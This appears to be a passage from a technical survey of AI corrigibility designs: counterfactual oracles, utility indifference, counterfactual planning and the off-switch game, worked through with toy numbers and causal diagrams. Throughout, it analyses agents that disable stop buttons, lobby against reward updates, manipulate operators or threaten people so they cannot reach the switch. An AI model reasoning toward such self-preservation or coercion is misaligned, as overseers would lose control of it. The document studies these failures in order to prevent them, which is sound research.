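Armstrong and O'Rourke warn users not to put the same question to another oracle after an erasure. If they do, the original oracle is predicting a world in which people have read the other oracle's forecast. In the firm example, suppose two counterfactual oracles serve as each other's backup. If the backup answers "fails" and people read it, the firm fails with probability 0.9, so "fails" is also the best answer for the oracle whose answer was erased. The same is true with the roles swapped, so both oracles can settle on "fails", even though neither can influence its own reward through the world. They could also settle on "survives", which would be right with probability 0.8.

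One careful user can't avoid this alone. A comment on Wei Dai's post points out that several groups might build counterfactual oracles independently, for example to predict the stock market. Unless the groups erase their answers at the same times, each oracle will learn from a world that the others' published forecasts have influenced. A diagram needs at least two oracles to show this problem, as a path from each oracle's answer through the world to the other's reward.

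#### Rare erasures

The oracle learns only from erased answers, but users will want few erasures because an erased answer is of no use to the person who asked. If the system erases 1% of answers, it takes 50,000 questions to produce 500 training examples. Until the oracle has learned enough, it may give bad or dangerous answers by accident, and people will read 99% of its answers. Developers can reduce this problem by training the oracle on old records first and then using the erasures to keep it up to date.

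Rare erasures also make small flaws in the reward more serious. Suppose a bug gives 5% of the normal reward for correct forecasts that people have read. At an erasure rate of 1%, "fails" then has an expected reward of about 0.0476 and "survives" about 0.0466, so the oracle again chooses the self-fulfilling answer. If the system erased half of the answers, the same bug would not change the oracle's choice. The twin network has no arrow for the bug, and the graph does not show how large a bug the design can tolerate.

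#### Answers that mislead once people read them

Even a perfect counterfactual oracle describes a world in which nobody has read its answer. Heitzig objects that anyone who asks a question intends to read the reply, so the answer "describes the wrong world". How much this matters depends on what the answer is for. Someone who wants a warning needs to know what would happen if nobody reacted, because the aim is to prevent it. The answer is less useful to an investor who needs to know next year's profit. In Armstrong and O'Rourke's experiment, this investor would read a prediction of 6, but the company would earn 7.8.

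The oracle's answer can also cause harm that the oracle has no incentive to cause. If the example is changed so that the firm fails with probability 0.6 when nobody reads a forecast, the counterfactual oracle answers "fails" because that is the more accurate answer for that case. Reading the answer then raises the risk of failure to 0.9. The extra failures are a side effect, and the oracle gains nothing from them.

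Heitzig instead proposes accepting the oracle's influence and removing its freedom to choose. The oracle reports a set of values instead of a single number. Whichever part of the set people adopt as their forecast, the resulting probability must lie within the set. Each value in the set must also be the probability that would result from adopting some part of it. Several sets may meet these conditions, so the oracle must report the smallest, which always exists.

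For simple questions about probabilities, Heitzig restricts the answers to intervals. Under a mild assumption about how people react, one end of the interval is the value if no forecast were published. The other end is the value one would reach by publishing a forecast, updating it to match the reaction, and repeating until it stopped changing. For the company that would have earned 6, this process gives 7.8, then 8.88, and eventually 10.5, so the oracle would report a profit between 6 and 10.5. This answer is less precise, but it remains true after the investor sees it.

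## Off-switch indifference through compensating rewards

Utility indifference aims to ensure that a machine gains nothing from controlling its off-switch, just as counterfactual oracles gain nothing from the effects of their answers. Pressing the switch still ends the task and its reward, but the machine then gets a compensating reward equal to what it would otherwise have received.

Armstrong (2010), in *Utility indifference*, imagines an AI that people can blow up at the first sign of betrayal. An ordinary AI would try to seize the detonator before betraying them. An AI that didn't care whether the explosives went off would probably leave the detonator alone even if it betrayed people, because a plan with fewer steps is less likely to fail. The obvious way to create this indifference is to make destruction worth as much to the AI as a successful betrayal, but designers who knew what betrayal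 was worth to the AI could simply lower that value.

Armstrong's method works without this knowledge. Let u be the AI's utility function, whatever it contains, and let X be the event that sets off the explosives. In every future where X happens, the AI's utility becomes

v = u − E[u | X] + E[u | not X]

where both averages are over futures with the same history up to X. The subtraction cancels what the AI expects after X, and the addition replaces it with what the AI would expect otherwise. Armstrong suggests using something like a quantum measurement for X, so that the probability of X stays constant. A button that a person presses offers no such guarantee, which causes some of the problems described below.

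### The size of the payment

The simplest version adds a fixed reward to the machine's utility whenever the button is pressed. In the stop-button example, leaving the button alone leads to a press 40% of the time, so a reward of 10 adds 4 to the expected utility of that option. It adds 10 to the expected utility of pressing the button and nothing to that of disabling it.

| Payment after a press | Leave | Disable | Press | What the machine does |
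|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6 | 9 | −1 | disables the button |
| 5 | 8 | 9 | 4 | disables the button |
| 10 | 10 | 9 | 9 | leaves it alone |
| 12 | 10.8 | 9 | 11 | presses the button |

Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015) prove in *Corrigibility* that both kinds of failure are general. The machine will accept a loss to make a button press less likely if the compensating reward is low enough, or more likely if the reward is high enough. They warn that a machine with an incentive to cause a press might, if it can't reach the button, do harm on purpose so that people press it.

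Simulations in Holtman (2019), *Corrigibility with Utility Preservation*, show the same pattern. A simulated agent runs a car factory and earns a reward of 2 for each petrol car. When people press a button to stop petrol car production, the agent starts earning its reward from electric cars instead. The agent can give up some production to lobby for an earlier or later press. When an electric car was worth 0.5, 1 or 1.5 after the press, the agent lobbied for a later press. At 2.5 and above it lobbied for an earlier one, and at 2 it didn't lobby.

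If interfering with the button takes effort, the compensating reward doesn't have to be exact, but it has to be more precise the less effort interfering takes. In the stop-button example, where the effort is 1, any compensating reward between 7.5 and about 11.7 makes leaving the button alone the best option. If the effort falls to 0.1, the range shrinks to between 9.75 and about 10.2.

A fixed payment can also go out of date. Suppose the machine finds a way to double its output to 20 while the payment stays at 10. It now expects 16 from leaving the button alone and 19 from disabling it, so it disables the button.

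### One graph for every payment

Most remedies in earlier sections remove a path from the decision to the reward. Utility indifference keeps the path D → B → W → U and makes the payment depend on the button, which adds a single arrow, B → U, and so a second path, D → B → U. The arrows are the same for payments of 5, 10 and 12, so the same graph represents a machine that disables its button, one that leaves it alone and one that presses it.

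When the compensating reward is 10, pressing the button lowers utility by 10 through B → W → U and raises it by 10 through B → U, so the two effects cancel. The machine leaves the button alone and gets a utility of 10, and it would still get 10 if the button behaved as it does under "disable" or "press". By the definition in *Agent Incentives*, it therefore has no instrumental control incentive on the button.

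The graph still admits this incentive, because other payments produce it. With a payment of 5, the machine disables the button and earns 9, but it would earn 7 if the button behaved as it does under "leave". With a payment of 12, the machine presses the button and earns 11, but it would earn 9 if the button behaved as it does under "disable".

A compensating reward of 8 leads to the right behavior without removing the incentive. The machine leaves the button alone and receives 9.2, but it would receive 10 if the button behaved as it does under "disable". Disabling the button takes 1 unit of effort, which is more than the 0.8 the machine would gain. If the effort fell below 0.8, the machine would disable the button.

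The cancellation becomes visible in the graph if we merge the output W into the utility U. At a payment of 10, the utility is then 10 minus the machine's effort, whether or not anyone presses the button, so we can drop the arrow B → U and keep only D → B and D → U. No path runs from the decision through the button to the utility, so the merged graph does not admit an instrumental control incentive on the button. At payments of 5 and 12, the arrow B → U has to stay.

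The merged graph therefore distinguishes the exact compensating reward from the others, but someone must do the arithmetic first, because the graph only records the result.

Merging also hides the assumption that a press stops the output. Suppose the button behaved as it does under "leave" but the output took its value under "disable", which is always 10. The machine would then receive both the output and the payment 40% of the time, for an average of 14 instead of 10. If the machine could build a helper that kept working after a press, every press would be worth 20, and the machine would press the button itself.

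### Letting the machine calculate the payment

Soares and colleagues deal with changing circumstances by having the machine calculate the payment. Let a be the machine's first action, U_N the utility function for its normal task, and U_S a utility function that rewards shutting down properly. The machine's utility is U_N if nobody presses the button and U_S + f(a) if somebody does, where

f(a) = E[U_N | no press; a] − E[U_S | press; a]

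The first term compensates the machine for the work it would have done without a press. The second cancels the utility it expects after a press, including utility from anything a helper would produce. The expected utility of action a is therefore E[U_N | no press; a], however likely a press is.

The compensating reward does not depend on what the machine does after a press, so the machine then acts only on U_S and shuts down. Before a press, it will not sacrifice any utility just to change the probability of a press. It pursues U_N as if nobody will press the button.

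In the stop-button example, let U_N and U_S both be the output minus the machine's effort. The payment for "leave" is then 10 − 0 = 10. The payment for "press" is undefined because the formula uses the average utility when nobody presses the button, which never happens under that action. The payment for "disable" is also undefined because the formula uses the average utility when someone presses the button, which never happens under "disable". One solution is to require that a press always has a probability strictly between 0 and 1, as Carey and Everitt (2023) do in *Human Control*.

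Another option is to calculate the payment causally. The formula above uses the evidential method, which conditions on an unpressed button and so uses only cases where the button happens to stay unpressed. The causal method sets the button's state by intervention. For "press", setting the button to unpressed gives 10 − 1 = 9, and setting it to pressed gives 0 − 1 = −1, so the payment is again 10. The causal payment for "disable" is also 10, although the machine never receives it. The expected utilities are therefore 10, 9 and 9, the same as with a fixed payment of 10.

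The technique also works for changes other than a shutdown. *'Indifference' methods for managing agent rewards* (Armstrong and O'Rourke, 2017) describes a robot that hands out wristbands to adults at the entrance to a concert and later serves drinks to people wearing them. If the robot adds up its rewards from both jobs, it gives everyone a wristband so that it can serve more drinks. Its average reward is then 0.99 per person, compared with about 0.50 if it gives wristbands only to people who look old enough. A compensating reward between the two jobs cancels the reward the robot expects from the second. The robot then gives wristbands only to people who look old enough, and still serves drinks afterward.

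### No reason to keep the button working

*Corrigibility* lists five requirements for a machine with a shutdown button. The machine must shut down when someone presses the button, and it must have no incentive to prevent or to cause a press. It may build other machines only if they also obey the button. Otherwise, it should pursue its normal task.

Utility indifference fails the requirement about other machines. Soares and colleagues imagine a machine that writes the software for heavy construction equipment. Suppose the project is worth 10, and making the equipment obey the button would reduce that value by 0.1. After a press, U_S is 0 if everything stops and −1,000 if the equipment keeps running. The table shows what the machine receives in each case.

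| Equipment | If nobody presses | U_S after a press | Payment | Total after a press |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Obeys the button | 9.9 | 0 | 9.9 | 9.9 |
| Ignores the button | 10 | −1,000 | 1,010 | 10 |

When the machine builds equipment that ignores the button, U_S imposes a large penalty, but the compensating reward grows by the same amount and cancels it. The term that stops the machine from exploiting a helper also removes its incentive to make sure the helper obeys. *Utility indifference*, a page on the AI alignment website Arbital, traces the problem to the minus sign in front of U_S.

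By the same reasoning, the machine would use the button itself for spare parts if that raised its output from 10 to 10.1, even though it is indifferent to whether the button is pressed.

Armstrong and O'Rourke note a similar weakness in their corrective reward. An agent would neither gain nor lose anything by deleting it. They suggest subtracting slightly less than the full expected reward after the change. If the payment for the construction equipment canceled only 99% of U_S, a press with disobedient equipment would be worth −1,000 + 10 + 990 = 0. With a 40% chance of a press, the machine would expect 6 from disobedient equipment and 9.9 from obedient equipment, so it would make the equipment obey. But the machine would no longer be exactly indifferent to a press. If the equipment had stopped obeying by accident, the machine would gain 10 by preventing one.

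The timing of the calculation matters too. *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (2017) describes a naive version in which the compensating reward equals the reward the agent expects once it has reached a state where someone can press the shutdown button. The agent may still have an incentive to avoid that state, or to turn itself into an agent without a button. The paper suggests setting the compensating reward equal to the reward the agent would have expected from avoiding shutdown.

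### Managing the news

Setting the compensating reward to the evidential expectation E[U_N | no press] creates a further problem. In an example from *Corrigibility*, U_N is 10 if a coin lands heads and 0 if it lands tails. The machine can watch the coin, or it can build an arm that presses the shutdown button if the coin lands tails. Watching has an expected value of 5. With the arm, the button stays unpressed only when the coin lands heads, so E[U_N | no press] is 10, and the machine receives 10 whether or not the arm presses the button. The machine therefore builds the arm, although the arm has no effect on the coin.

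In the diagram, the coin has arrows to the utility and the button, since the arm responds to the coin. This makes the button a collider on the path D → B ← coin → U. Conditioning on an unpressed button opens the path, so the machine's decision becomes evidence about the coin, which it cannot influence. The compensating reward is then higher for decisions that suggest a favorable coin result.

A machine like this would accept wild gambles and arrange for a press after every disappointing result. If it couldn't access the button, it might commit to destructive acts after bad news so that people would press the button. It would also have a reason to stop people from pressing it after good news. So the compensating reward doesn't fully meet the requirements against preventing and causing presses either.

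Soares and colleagues suggest that counterfactual reasoning might fix this, but calculating the payment causally is not enough. If we set the button to unpressed, the coin still has an even chance of landing heads, so the payment is 5. The machine with the arm then receives 10 after heads and 5 after tails, an average of 7.5, which is still better than watching.

Causal indifference, which Carey and Everitt credit to a 2016 proposal, changes the whole objective instead. The machine chooses the policy that maximizes

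E[U_N | do(no press)] + E[U_S | do(press)]

Under this objective, the arm is useless because it doesn't change the coin's chances. The machine also makes its construction equipment respond to the button, since that is worth 9.9 + 0 instead of 10 − 1,000. In the stop-button example, "leave" scores 10 and the other two options each score 8.

Carey and Everitt use the same diagram for utility indifference and causal indifference. In it, the agent chooses as if its decision had no effect on whether it receives a shutdown instruction, so it has no incentive to control the instruction. The diagram fits causal indifference exactly, but it fits utility indifference only if nothing besides the agent's decision influences both the instruction and the reward. The coin violates this condition, as does a supervisor who tends to press the shutdown button when work is going badly.

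Causal indifference has its own problems. *Two problems with causal counterfactual utility indifference*, a post on the AI Alignment Forum, considers a version in which a hidden mechanism very occasionally jams the button or presses it automatically, and the machine earns utility only when this happens. Pushing or guarding the button makes no difference in those cases, so the machine has no reason to do either. But it acts as if the button's state had nothing to do with what people want, so it will accept bad bets about whether they will press it.

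The machine also plans for what people would do after finding that the button doesn't work. They might try to destroy the machine, which would interfere with its task, so it has a reason to prevent their resistance, for example through psychological manipulation.

Both kinds of indifference also permit manipulation that benefits the agent for other reasons. In one of Carey and Everitt's examples, manipulating an operator raises the agent's normal reward and may stop the operator from requesting a shutdown that they would prefer. With either method, the agent chooses to manipulate because it gains reward and has no reason to avoid the side effect on the operator's request.

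### A safety layer with the same diagram

Holtman (2020), in *AGI Agent Safety by Iteratively Improving the Utility Function*, extends compensation from a stop button to a terminal through which people can replace an agent's reward function. The agent has a permanent "container" reward function, which looks up the current "payload" reward function at the terminal. Let i be the current payload function and p the one from the previous step. While they are the same, the agent simply earns the reward that i gives. When they differ, it also receives a balancing term for that step:

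V_p − V_i

V_p is the most reward that an agent in the present state could expect if it followed the old payload function forever, and V_i is the same quantity for the new function. The balancing term therefore adds any reward the agent loses through the update, or subtracts any it gains.

Holtman tested the layer in another version of the car factory, which runs for 25 steps. The agent can build ten cars per step. At first it gets a reward of 2 for each petrol car and 1 for each electric car, but people will update the payload function after the sixth step so that the reward for each petrol car becomes −2. The agent can build nine cars instead of ten and use the remaining resources to lobby for a delay to the update. Lobbying lowers its reward by 2, while each step of delay adds 10, the difference between the rewards for ten petrol cars and ten electric ones.

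With 19 steps left after the update, and ignoring the discount on later rewards, the agent would have earned 380 under the old function and will earn 190 under the new one. The balancing term adds the difference of 190, so the agent gains nothing from a delay, and lobbying for one only means it builds one fewer car.

In a second toy world, if the factory keeps building petrol cars after the update, people conclude that the terminal is broken and disable the petrol-car machinery. The table compares results for different levels of lobbying power, the number of steps of delay that each act of lobbying causes.

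| Lobbying power | No layer, first world | With layer, first world | With layer, second world |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | no lobbying | no lobbying | no lobbying |
| 0.2 | lobbies once | no lobbying | no lobbying |
| 0.4 to 0.8 | lobbies repeatedly | no lobbying | lobbies repeatedly |
| 1 | lobbies repeatedly | no lobbying | no lobbying |
| 2 or 5 | prevents the update altogether | no lobbying | no lobbying |

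The lobbying in the second world comes from V_p. To calculate it, the agent simulates a virtual future in which it ignores the terminal and keeps building petrol cars. People in that future attack the factory, which makes V_p smaller. A later update postpones the virtual attack, so the real agent has a reason to lobby for a delay, even though the real factory would switch to electric cars and nobody would attack it. This resembles the forum post's problem with a jammed button, since in both cases the agent plans around people's reaction to a control that doesn't work.

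Holtman finds it encouraging that the lobbying disappears at higher levels of power. The virtual futures suggest that it disappears because a simulated agent with enough lobbying power can hold off the attack until the end of the run, which leaves the real agent little to gain from a delay. This explanation is less comforting, because the result may then depend on how easily people give in to lobbying in the virtual future.

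Holtman's 2019 paper presents an earlier agent of this kind that meets all five requirements from *Corrigibility*, including the one about other machines. A later version of that paper acknowledges that an agent can provably meet all five and still be less open to correction than one would like.

Holtman also drew a causal influence diagram of the agent with the safety layer. At each step, one node represents the terminal's signals and another represents the rest of the world. He points out that the diagram fits the unsafe baseline agent equally well, so it doesn't show what is special about the layer. Both agents can affect the terminal, and the terminal affects both agents' rewards. The agents differ only in the balancing term, which is part of the function at the reward nodes.

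The layer doesn't add an arrow, because the diagram combines the current and previous payload functions in one node. Drawing them separately would add an arrow from the previous function to the reward, making the safer agent's diagram look worse than the baseline's.

The diagram shows one assumption behind the layer, which is that the terminal's signals can affect the rest of the world only through the agent's actions. It has no arrow from the signals to the next state of the rest of the world. The terminal's physical parts belong to the rest of the world, so an agent that is indifferent to the signals may still take the terminal apart to repair its other equipment.

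In *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems*, Holtman calls the balancing term "more opaque" than a later design that produces exactly the same behavior. The later design has no balancing term and uses a separate planning diagram, in which no path leads from the agent's actions through the terminal's future signals to the agent's reward.

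## Separate diagrams for the world and for the agent's plan

According to *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems*, Holtman began looking in 2019 for a notation that would distinguish the safer agent from the unsafe one, and abandoned several versions before settling on two diagrams. In the resulting method, counterfactual planning, the agent looks for the best action in an imagined world that its designers have deliberately made different from the real one, then takes that action in the real world.

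### Two diagrams and a rule

The learning diagram shows the world in which the agent acts. It contains states, actions and a growing record of observations, each consisting of a state, the agent's action and the next state. A learning system turns this record into a function, L, that predicts how the world will respond to any action in any state.

The planning diagram shows the world that the agent imagines. It starts from the current state and uses L to get from each state to the next. It also contains the decision and utility nodes, so it has an optimal policy, π*. A rule joins the two diagrams:

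π(o, s) = π*(s)

o is the record so far, s is the current state and π is the policy the agent follows in the real world. At every step, the agent builds a new planning diagram from what it has learned, finds the best policy in that diagram and takes that policy's first action.

If the planning diagram has the same structure as the real world, the agent is an ordinary planning agent. Designers create a safety mechanism by deliberately making the planning diagram wrong in a chosen place. In one of Holtman's simplest examples, the planning diagram ends after N steps, although the agent will run indefinitely. The agent then never starts a scheme whose benefits come only after more than N steps, but an opponent could exploit this short-sightedness.

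The diagram of the agent's plan can be wrong about the world because it specifies an agent rather than describing the world. Holtman gives the example of a game in which a player adds up two dice. If the player throws two ones and writes down 12, this refutes a diagram meant as a theory of the game, but if the diagram is meant as the rulebook, the player has made a mistake.

### A button that does nothing in the plan

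Holtman's stop-button agent follows the planning diagram's policy in "go" mode and does nothing in "stop" mode. Pressing the button permanently switches the mode to "stop". The planning diagram contains the button but not the mode, so in the plan the agent keeps working even after someone presses the button. The agent therefore gains nothing in its plan by preventing a press.

The same agent has two other automatic stops that are also missing from the plan. One is a time limit, and the other stops the agent if the expected utility of its plan exceeds a set maximum, which Holtman treats as a sign that the agent has become too powerful. This second protection depends on choosing a good maximum, and no arrow represents it.

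In the stop-button example, the original diagram represents the real world, and a copy without the arrow B → W represents the machine's plan. In the copy, the output W is always 10. The machine uses the values in the copy to choose what to do, but its actual results still depend on the button.

| Decision | Expected utility in the plan | Expected utility in the real world |
|---|---|---|
| Leave | 10 | 6 |
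| Disable | 9 | 9 |
| Press | 9 | −1 |

The machine leaves the button alone, and the supervisor stops it 40% of the time. The plan's values are the same as with a compensating reward of exactly 10, but nobody has to calculate that reward. If the machine finds a way to double its output, the values become 20, 19 and 19, and it still leaves the button alone, although a fixed compensating reward of 10 would no longer be enough.

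The method also removes the reason to manage the news. In the earlier coin example, a machine built an arm that pressed the button after tails, because this raised its compensating reward. If the machine plans as if the button has no effect, the coin is worth 5 with or without the arm.

Deleting the arrow does not give the machine a reason to avoid pressing the button. In the plan, "press" is worse than "leave" only because it takes 1 unit of effort. If pressing took no effort, the two would tie.

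### Acting as if an event will never happen

Armstrong and O'Rourke described a version of this idea in 2017, before Holtman's diagrams. Their method, called effective disbelief, makes an agent behave as if a certain event could never happen. They compare a gambler who is convinced that a coin will land tails with one who has no such belief but gets the same reward whenever it lands heads, regardless of any bets. Both will bet on tails at any odds, so a designer can produce the same behavior by changing either the agent's beliefs or its reward.

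This equivalence requires an event whose probability the agent cannot influence, so it does not apply to a supervisor's button. Suppose the stop-button machine receives a fixed utility of 0 whenever someone presses the button. Its expected utilities for "leave" and "disable" are then the original 6 and 9, so it disables the button. If it instead plans as though nobody will press the button, its values for "leave" and "disable" match those from deleting B → W, and it leaves the button alone. Deleting the arrow also gives a value for "press", but "press" makes no sense in a plan that assumes the button is never pressed.

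### An input terminal with rerouted arrows

Holtman also applies the method to the input terminal through which people can replace an agent's reward function. Here I_t is the terminal's signal, which contains the reward function in force at step t, and X_t is the rest of the world, including the people and the physical terminal.

In the unsafe version, the planning diagram copies the real world, and each reward comes from the latest signal:

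R_t = I_t(X_t, X_{t+1})

The plan therefore contains the path A0 → I1 → R1, in which an action changes the terminal's signal and the signal changes a later reward.

Suppose the agent starts with a reward function that counts new paperclips. It can spend a step making 10 paperclips, or it can go to the terminal and enter a function that always returns 10^10000. Entering this function gives no reward in the first step but 10^10000 in the next. If people guarded the terminal, even a 1% chance of overcoming them would give an expected reward of 10^9998, so the agent would fight them.

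The safer version reroutes the arrows. Every reward in the plan now comes from the first signal, I0:

R_t = I_0(X_t, X_{t+1})

The designers also delete the information links from the signals to the actions. The agent can still imagine entering the huge function, but it continues to evaluate its plan by counting paperclips.

| First action | First reward, either version | Next reward, unsafe version | Next reward, safer version |
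|---|---|---|---|
| Make paperclips | 10 | at most 10 | at most 10 |
| Enter the huge function | 0 | 10^10000 | at most 10 |

The safer agent makes paperclips. If people enter a new function, the next plan starts with that function as I0, so the agent adopts it immediately.

Holtman calls a planning agent indifferent to a node if the agent's expected utility stays the same no matter what probability distribution the node has. The safer agent is indifferent to every signal after the first, because no path leads from those signals to a reward. Designers can always create indifference by deleting arrows, and deleting all the utility nodes would make the agent indifferent to everything. Removing the unwanted paths while keeping the agent useful is harder.

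### One behavior with two graphs

The planning diagram closely matches the one for the TI-ignoring agent, which scores the future by its current reward function and plans as if that function will never change. If we rename the terminal's first signal Θ1 and the rest of the world S, both diagrams have arrows from Θ1 to every later reward and no path from Θ2 to any reward. Given the same predictions about the world, the two agents choose the same actions. They also share weaknesses, such as being willing to accept a bribe in exchange for a new reward function. Holtman adds the learning diagram, which shows where the predictions come from and how the real agent uses the plan.

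*Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* states that the safer terminal agent behaves exactly like Holtman's earlier agent, which uses a balancing term. Holtman had proved in the earlier work that the agent with the balancing term always takes the action it would take if its current reward function were permanent. The terminal agent reaches the same action by planning with a permanent reward function from the start.

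Yet the path test gives different results for the two designs. The compensated agent's diagram has a path from its actions through the terminal's signal to its reward, so it allows for an incentive to control the signal. The terminal agent's planning diagram has no such path. Someone who saw only the agents' actions could not tell which agent had which diagram. The missing path makes the terminal agent's indifference easier to verify, because a reader can check the graph instead of working through a proof, but it does not make the agent safer than the compensated agent.

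Both agents therefore also lobby in the same circumstances, as in Holtman's second car-factory world. The terminal agent's plan contains the same broken terminal and the same people who attack the factory because of it. Those people's decisions belong to X, the rest of the world, which still has a path to the reward, so the agent is not indifferent to what people do about the signal, even though it is indifferent to the signal itself.

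### Incentives that remain in the plan

Holtman calls such incentives indirect and gives a harsher example. A paperclip-making agent might consider threatening to kill people unless they help it. The threat is more likely to work if the agent first blocks access to the stop button. In the agent's plan, the button has no effect on the agent, but the people it imagines behave like real people, who rely on the button for protection.

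In the stop-button example, this adds a path from the decision to the output that runs through people's access to the button and then their cooperation. Suppose a threat raises the output by 3 if the machine has disabled the button, and has no effect otherwise. Disabling the button and making the threat is then worth 10 + 3 − 1 = 12 in the plan, compared with 10 for leaving the button alone. Deleting B → W does not block this path.

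The agent loses this incentive if its plan predicts that the supervisors will always reach the button first. If the plan predicts that coercion will succeed, the expected utility may rise above the set maximum and trigger the automatic stop before the agent acts. Holtman acknowledges that the agent is unsafe if neither happens.

Designers who can read and edit the imagined world could give its people powerful weapons that do not exist in reality, so that the agent expects to lose a fight. This could backfire for the terminal agent, because the imagined people may already attack it over the broken terminal. Holtman thinks it safer to remove some of the people's real weapons from the imagined world, as a stop button that works only in reality already does, so that the agent cannot prepare for them.

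Like the compensated agent, the terminal agent may also take apart the physical terminal for parts or metal. Holtman suggests putting the terminal far from the factory and keeping an easier source of parts and scrap metal nearby. People have to make these arrangements in the real world, because the agent learns its plan from it. The arrangements make some actions easier or harder but don't change the arrows.

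As with compensating rewards, the agent has no reason to put a stop button on any second machine it builds. The limit applies to the combined expected utility of both machines, so it may stop the first machine before the second is finished. If the total passes the limit only after the second machine has started, only the first machine stops. In 2021, Holtman considered the general problem unsolved.

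### Blindness to coming updates

An agent that plans as if its reward function were permanent prepares badly for a change to it, even one it could predict perfectly. Holtman calls this "bureaucratic blindness" and demonstrates it with the compensated agent, which behaves the same way as the terminal agent.

In one simulation, people will switch the factory from petrol cars to electric cars after the agent's sixth action. The agent has a single opportunity to stop production for one step and build extra petrol-car machinery, which would raise output from 10 to 16 cars per step. Each car earns 2 units of reward, so stopping loses 20 units and the new machinery adds 12 per step. In the agent's plan, the investment recovers the loss within two steps. When the opportunity came at the sixth action, the agent took it, but the switch followed immediately and the agent never used the machinery. An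 agent with no balancing term and little power to delay the switch declined the same investment.

Neglected maintenance can do more lasting damage. In another simulation, the electric-car machinery would break beyond repair at step 10 unless the agent stopped to maintain it at step 3. The agent was making petrol cars at step 3 and had no incentive to stop. After the update, it made electric cars for three steps until the machinery broke, and then it could make nothing more. The agent did the maintenance when Holtman added a penalty of 10,000 for losing the ability to make electric cars. Designers can use similar penalties to protect other abilities, but they have to anticipate which abilities people may want later.

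Holtman sees the blindness as partly useful. Civil servants often keep approving grants under an old policy until a new one takes effect, even if they know why the old one failed. This leaves the decision to change policy to the people in charge. The comparison is a reasonable defense of an agent that does not lobby, but it does not justify wasting resources on machinery that the agent will never use.

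### An oracle whose answers vanish only in the plan

Holtman's counterfactual oracle uses a planning diagram in which people always see a blank screen. The oracle chooses the answer that best predicts what will happen in that world, then displays it to real people. As in the twin network, no arrow leads from the answer to the world that determines the reward, so the oracle has no incentive to make self-fulfilling prophecies. Unlike the oracle that learns from random erasures, it doesn't have to withhold answers from its users.

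The drawback is a lack of evidence. Holtman notes that the learning system has to predict how people react to a blank screen, although its record contains no blank screens. In the earlier example of the firm, an oracle that has observed only what happens after people read "fails" or "survives" may wrongly assume that a blank screen has the same effect as "fails". It would then answer "fails", and real investors would read this and ruin the firm. This harm would occur even though the oracle gains nothing from it and the diagram is still free of the unwanted path.

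Holtman suggests two sources of evidence. The first is occasional real erasures, brought back as experiments. The second is periods when people were reading answers to different questions, since investors learn as little about the firm from an answer about the weather as from a blank screen.

*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) proposes asking a non-agentic AI similar questions about how likely an event would be if the AI's output had no influence, for instance because someone deleted it immediately. The paper warns that if the imagined situation contradicts the training data, the conditional probability is undefined and any answer could seem valid. As a safeguard, it proposes a second copy of the AI that judges whether showing people the answer would cause harm but does not change the answer.

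### How this differs from hiding the switch

Holtman (2021), in *Counterfactual Planning*, presented these designs in a series of posts on the AI Alignment Forum. One reader asked how they differ from building an off-switch and not telling the machine about it. A machine that plans with everything it knows will start to protect itself once it discovers the switch. Holtman's agent can know all about the switch and predict accurately when people will press it without starting to protect itself, because in its plan a press does not affect its ability to act.

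Holtman's designers do not have to find the part of a learned model that represents being switched off, even if the model represents it in several unconnected ways. They fix the large-scale structure of the plan by hand, and the learning system supplies only the predictions of how the world responds to the agent's actions. The real agent stops because its own program chooses to do nothing, and this program is not part of what L predicts.

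This solution works only if the button acts through the agent's program. If pressing it instead cut the power to the agent's motors, the power cut would be an event in the outside world, and an accurate learning system would include it in the plan. The path from the button to the output would then return.

The learning system can also restore the path by mistake. Holtman describes a model that ignores the action under consideration and instead predicts what the agent's actual computer would do. Such a model could fit every past observation, because the computer chose all the past actions, but the agent it simulates might stop when someone presses the button. Random experiments usually expose the error, because they include actions that the computer would not normally choose. A preference for simpler models also helps.

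Removing something more specific from a plan is harder. Holtman (2021), in *Demanding and Designing Aligned Cognitive Architectures*, imagines a company whose AI treats regulatory fines as a business cost and mistreats only the customers who are unlikely to complain. A regulator could require the company to remove the regulator from the AI's model of the world, so that the AI no longer connects its treatment of customers with fines. Alternatively, the company could leave fines out of the profit that the AI maximizes, although the AI might still learn about the regulator's other effects on profit. Programmers can delete the regulator from a model they built by hand. In a deep learning model, knowledge about the regulator is spread across a huge set of numbers, and Holtman described editing those numbers reliably as an open research problem.

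## Off-switches an agent has reason to keep

A compensating reward or an edited planning diagram can stop a machine from resisting shutdown, but neither gives it a reason to keep its off-switch working. *AGI Safety Literature Review* (2018) classes these approaches as indifference and ignorance, respectively, and adds a third, uncertainty. If a machine is unsure how much its task is worth to people, their decision to switch it off is evidence about that value, so it may have a reason to preserve their ability to do so.

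### The off-switch game

Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *The Off-Switch Game*, describe a robot that is considering an action whose value to a human is U_a. The robot wants to maximize this value but doesn't know it, while the human does. The robot has three options:

- act at once, bypassing the off-switch, for a payoff of U_a
- switch itself off, for a payoff of 0
- announce the action and wait, so that the human either allows it (U_a) or switches the robot off (0)

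A rational human allows the action exactly when U_a is at least 0. Waiting therefore keeps every good outcome and replaces every bad one with 0. The robot's incentive to wait is

Δ = E[ π(U_a) · U_a ] − max{ E[U_a], 0 }

where π(U_a) is the probability that the human allows an action of value U_a. If the human is rational, Δ is never negative. It is positive whenever the robot thinks that the action could turn out either good or bad, even if it is almost certain that the action is good.

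The argument fails if the human's choice is independent of U_a. Suppose the human allows the action with a fixed probability p. Waiting is then worth p · E[U_a], which is never more than the better of the other two options, so the robot gains nothing from the switch.

### A hidden value in the stop-button example

To adapt the stop-button example, let θ be the value of finishing the task, which is +10 with probability 0.6 and −10 with probability 0.4. The supervisor knows θ and presses the button when it is negative, so the overall chance of a press is still 0.4. W now records only whether the machine finishes the task. The utility is θ if it does and 0 if it doesn't, minus 1 for the effort of disabling or pressing the button.

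The diagram keeps its four original arrows and gains a circle for θ, with arrows θ → B and θ → U. It has no information link from θ to D because the machine can't observe θ.

| Decision D | Utility if θ = +10 | Utility if θ = −10 | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leave | 10 | 0 | 6 |
| Disable | 9 | −11 | 1 |
| Press | −1 | −1 | −1 |

The machine leaves the button alone without any compensating reward. Its expected utility is 6 with a working button and 2 without one, so it would also spend up to 4 units of effort to repair a broken button, while an indifferent machine would spend none.

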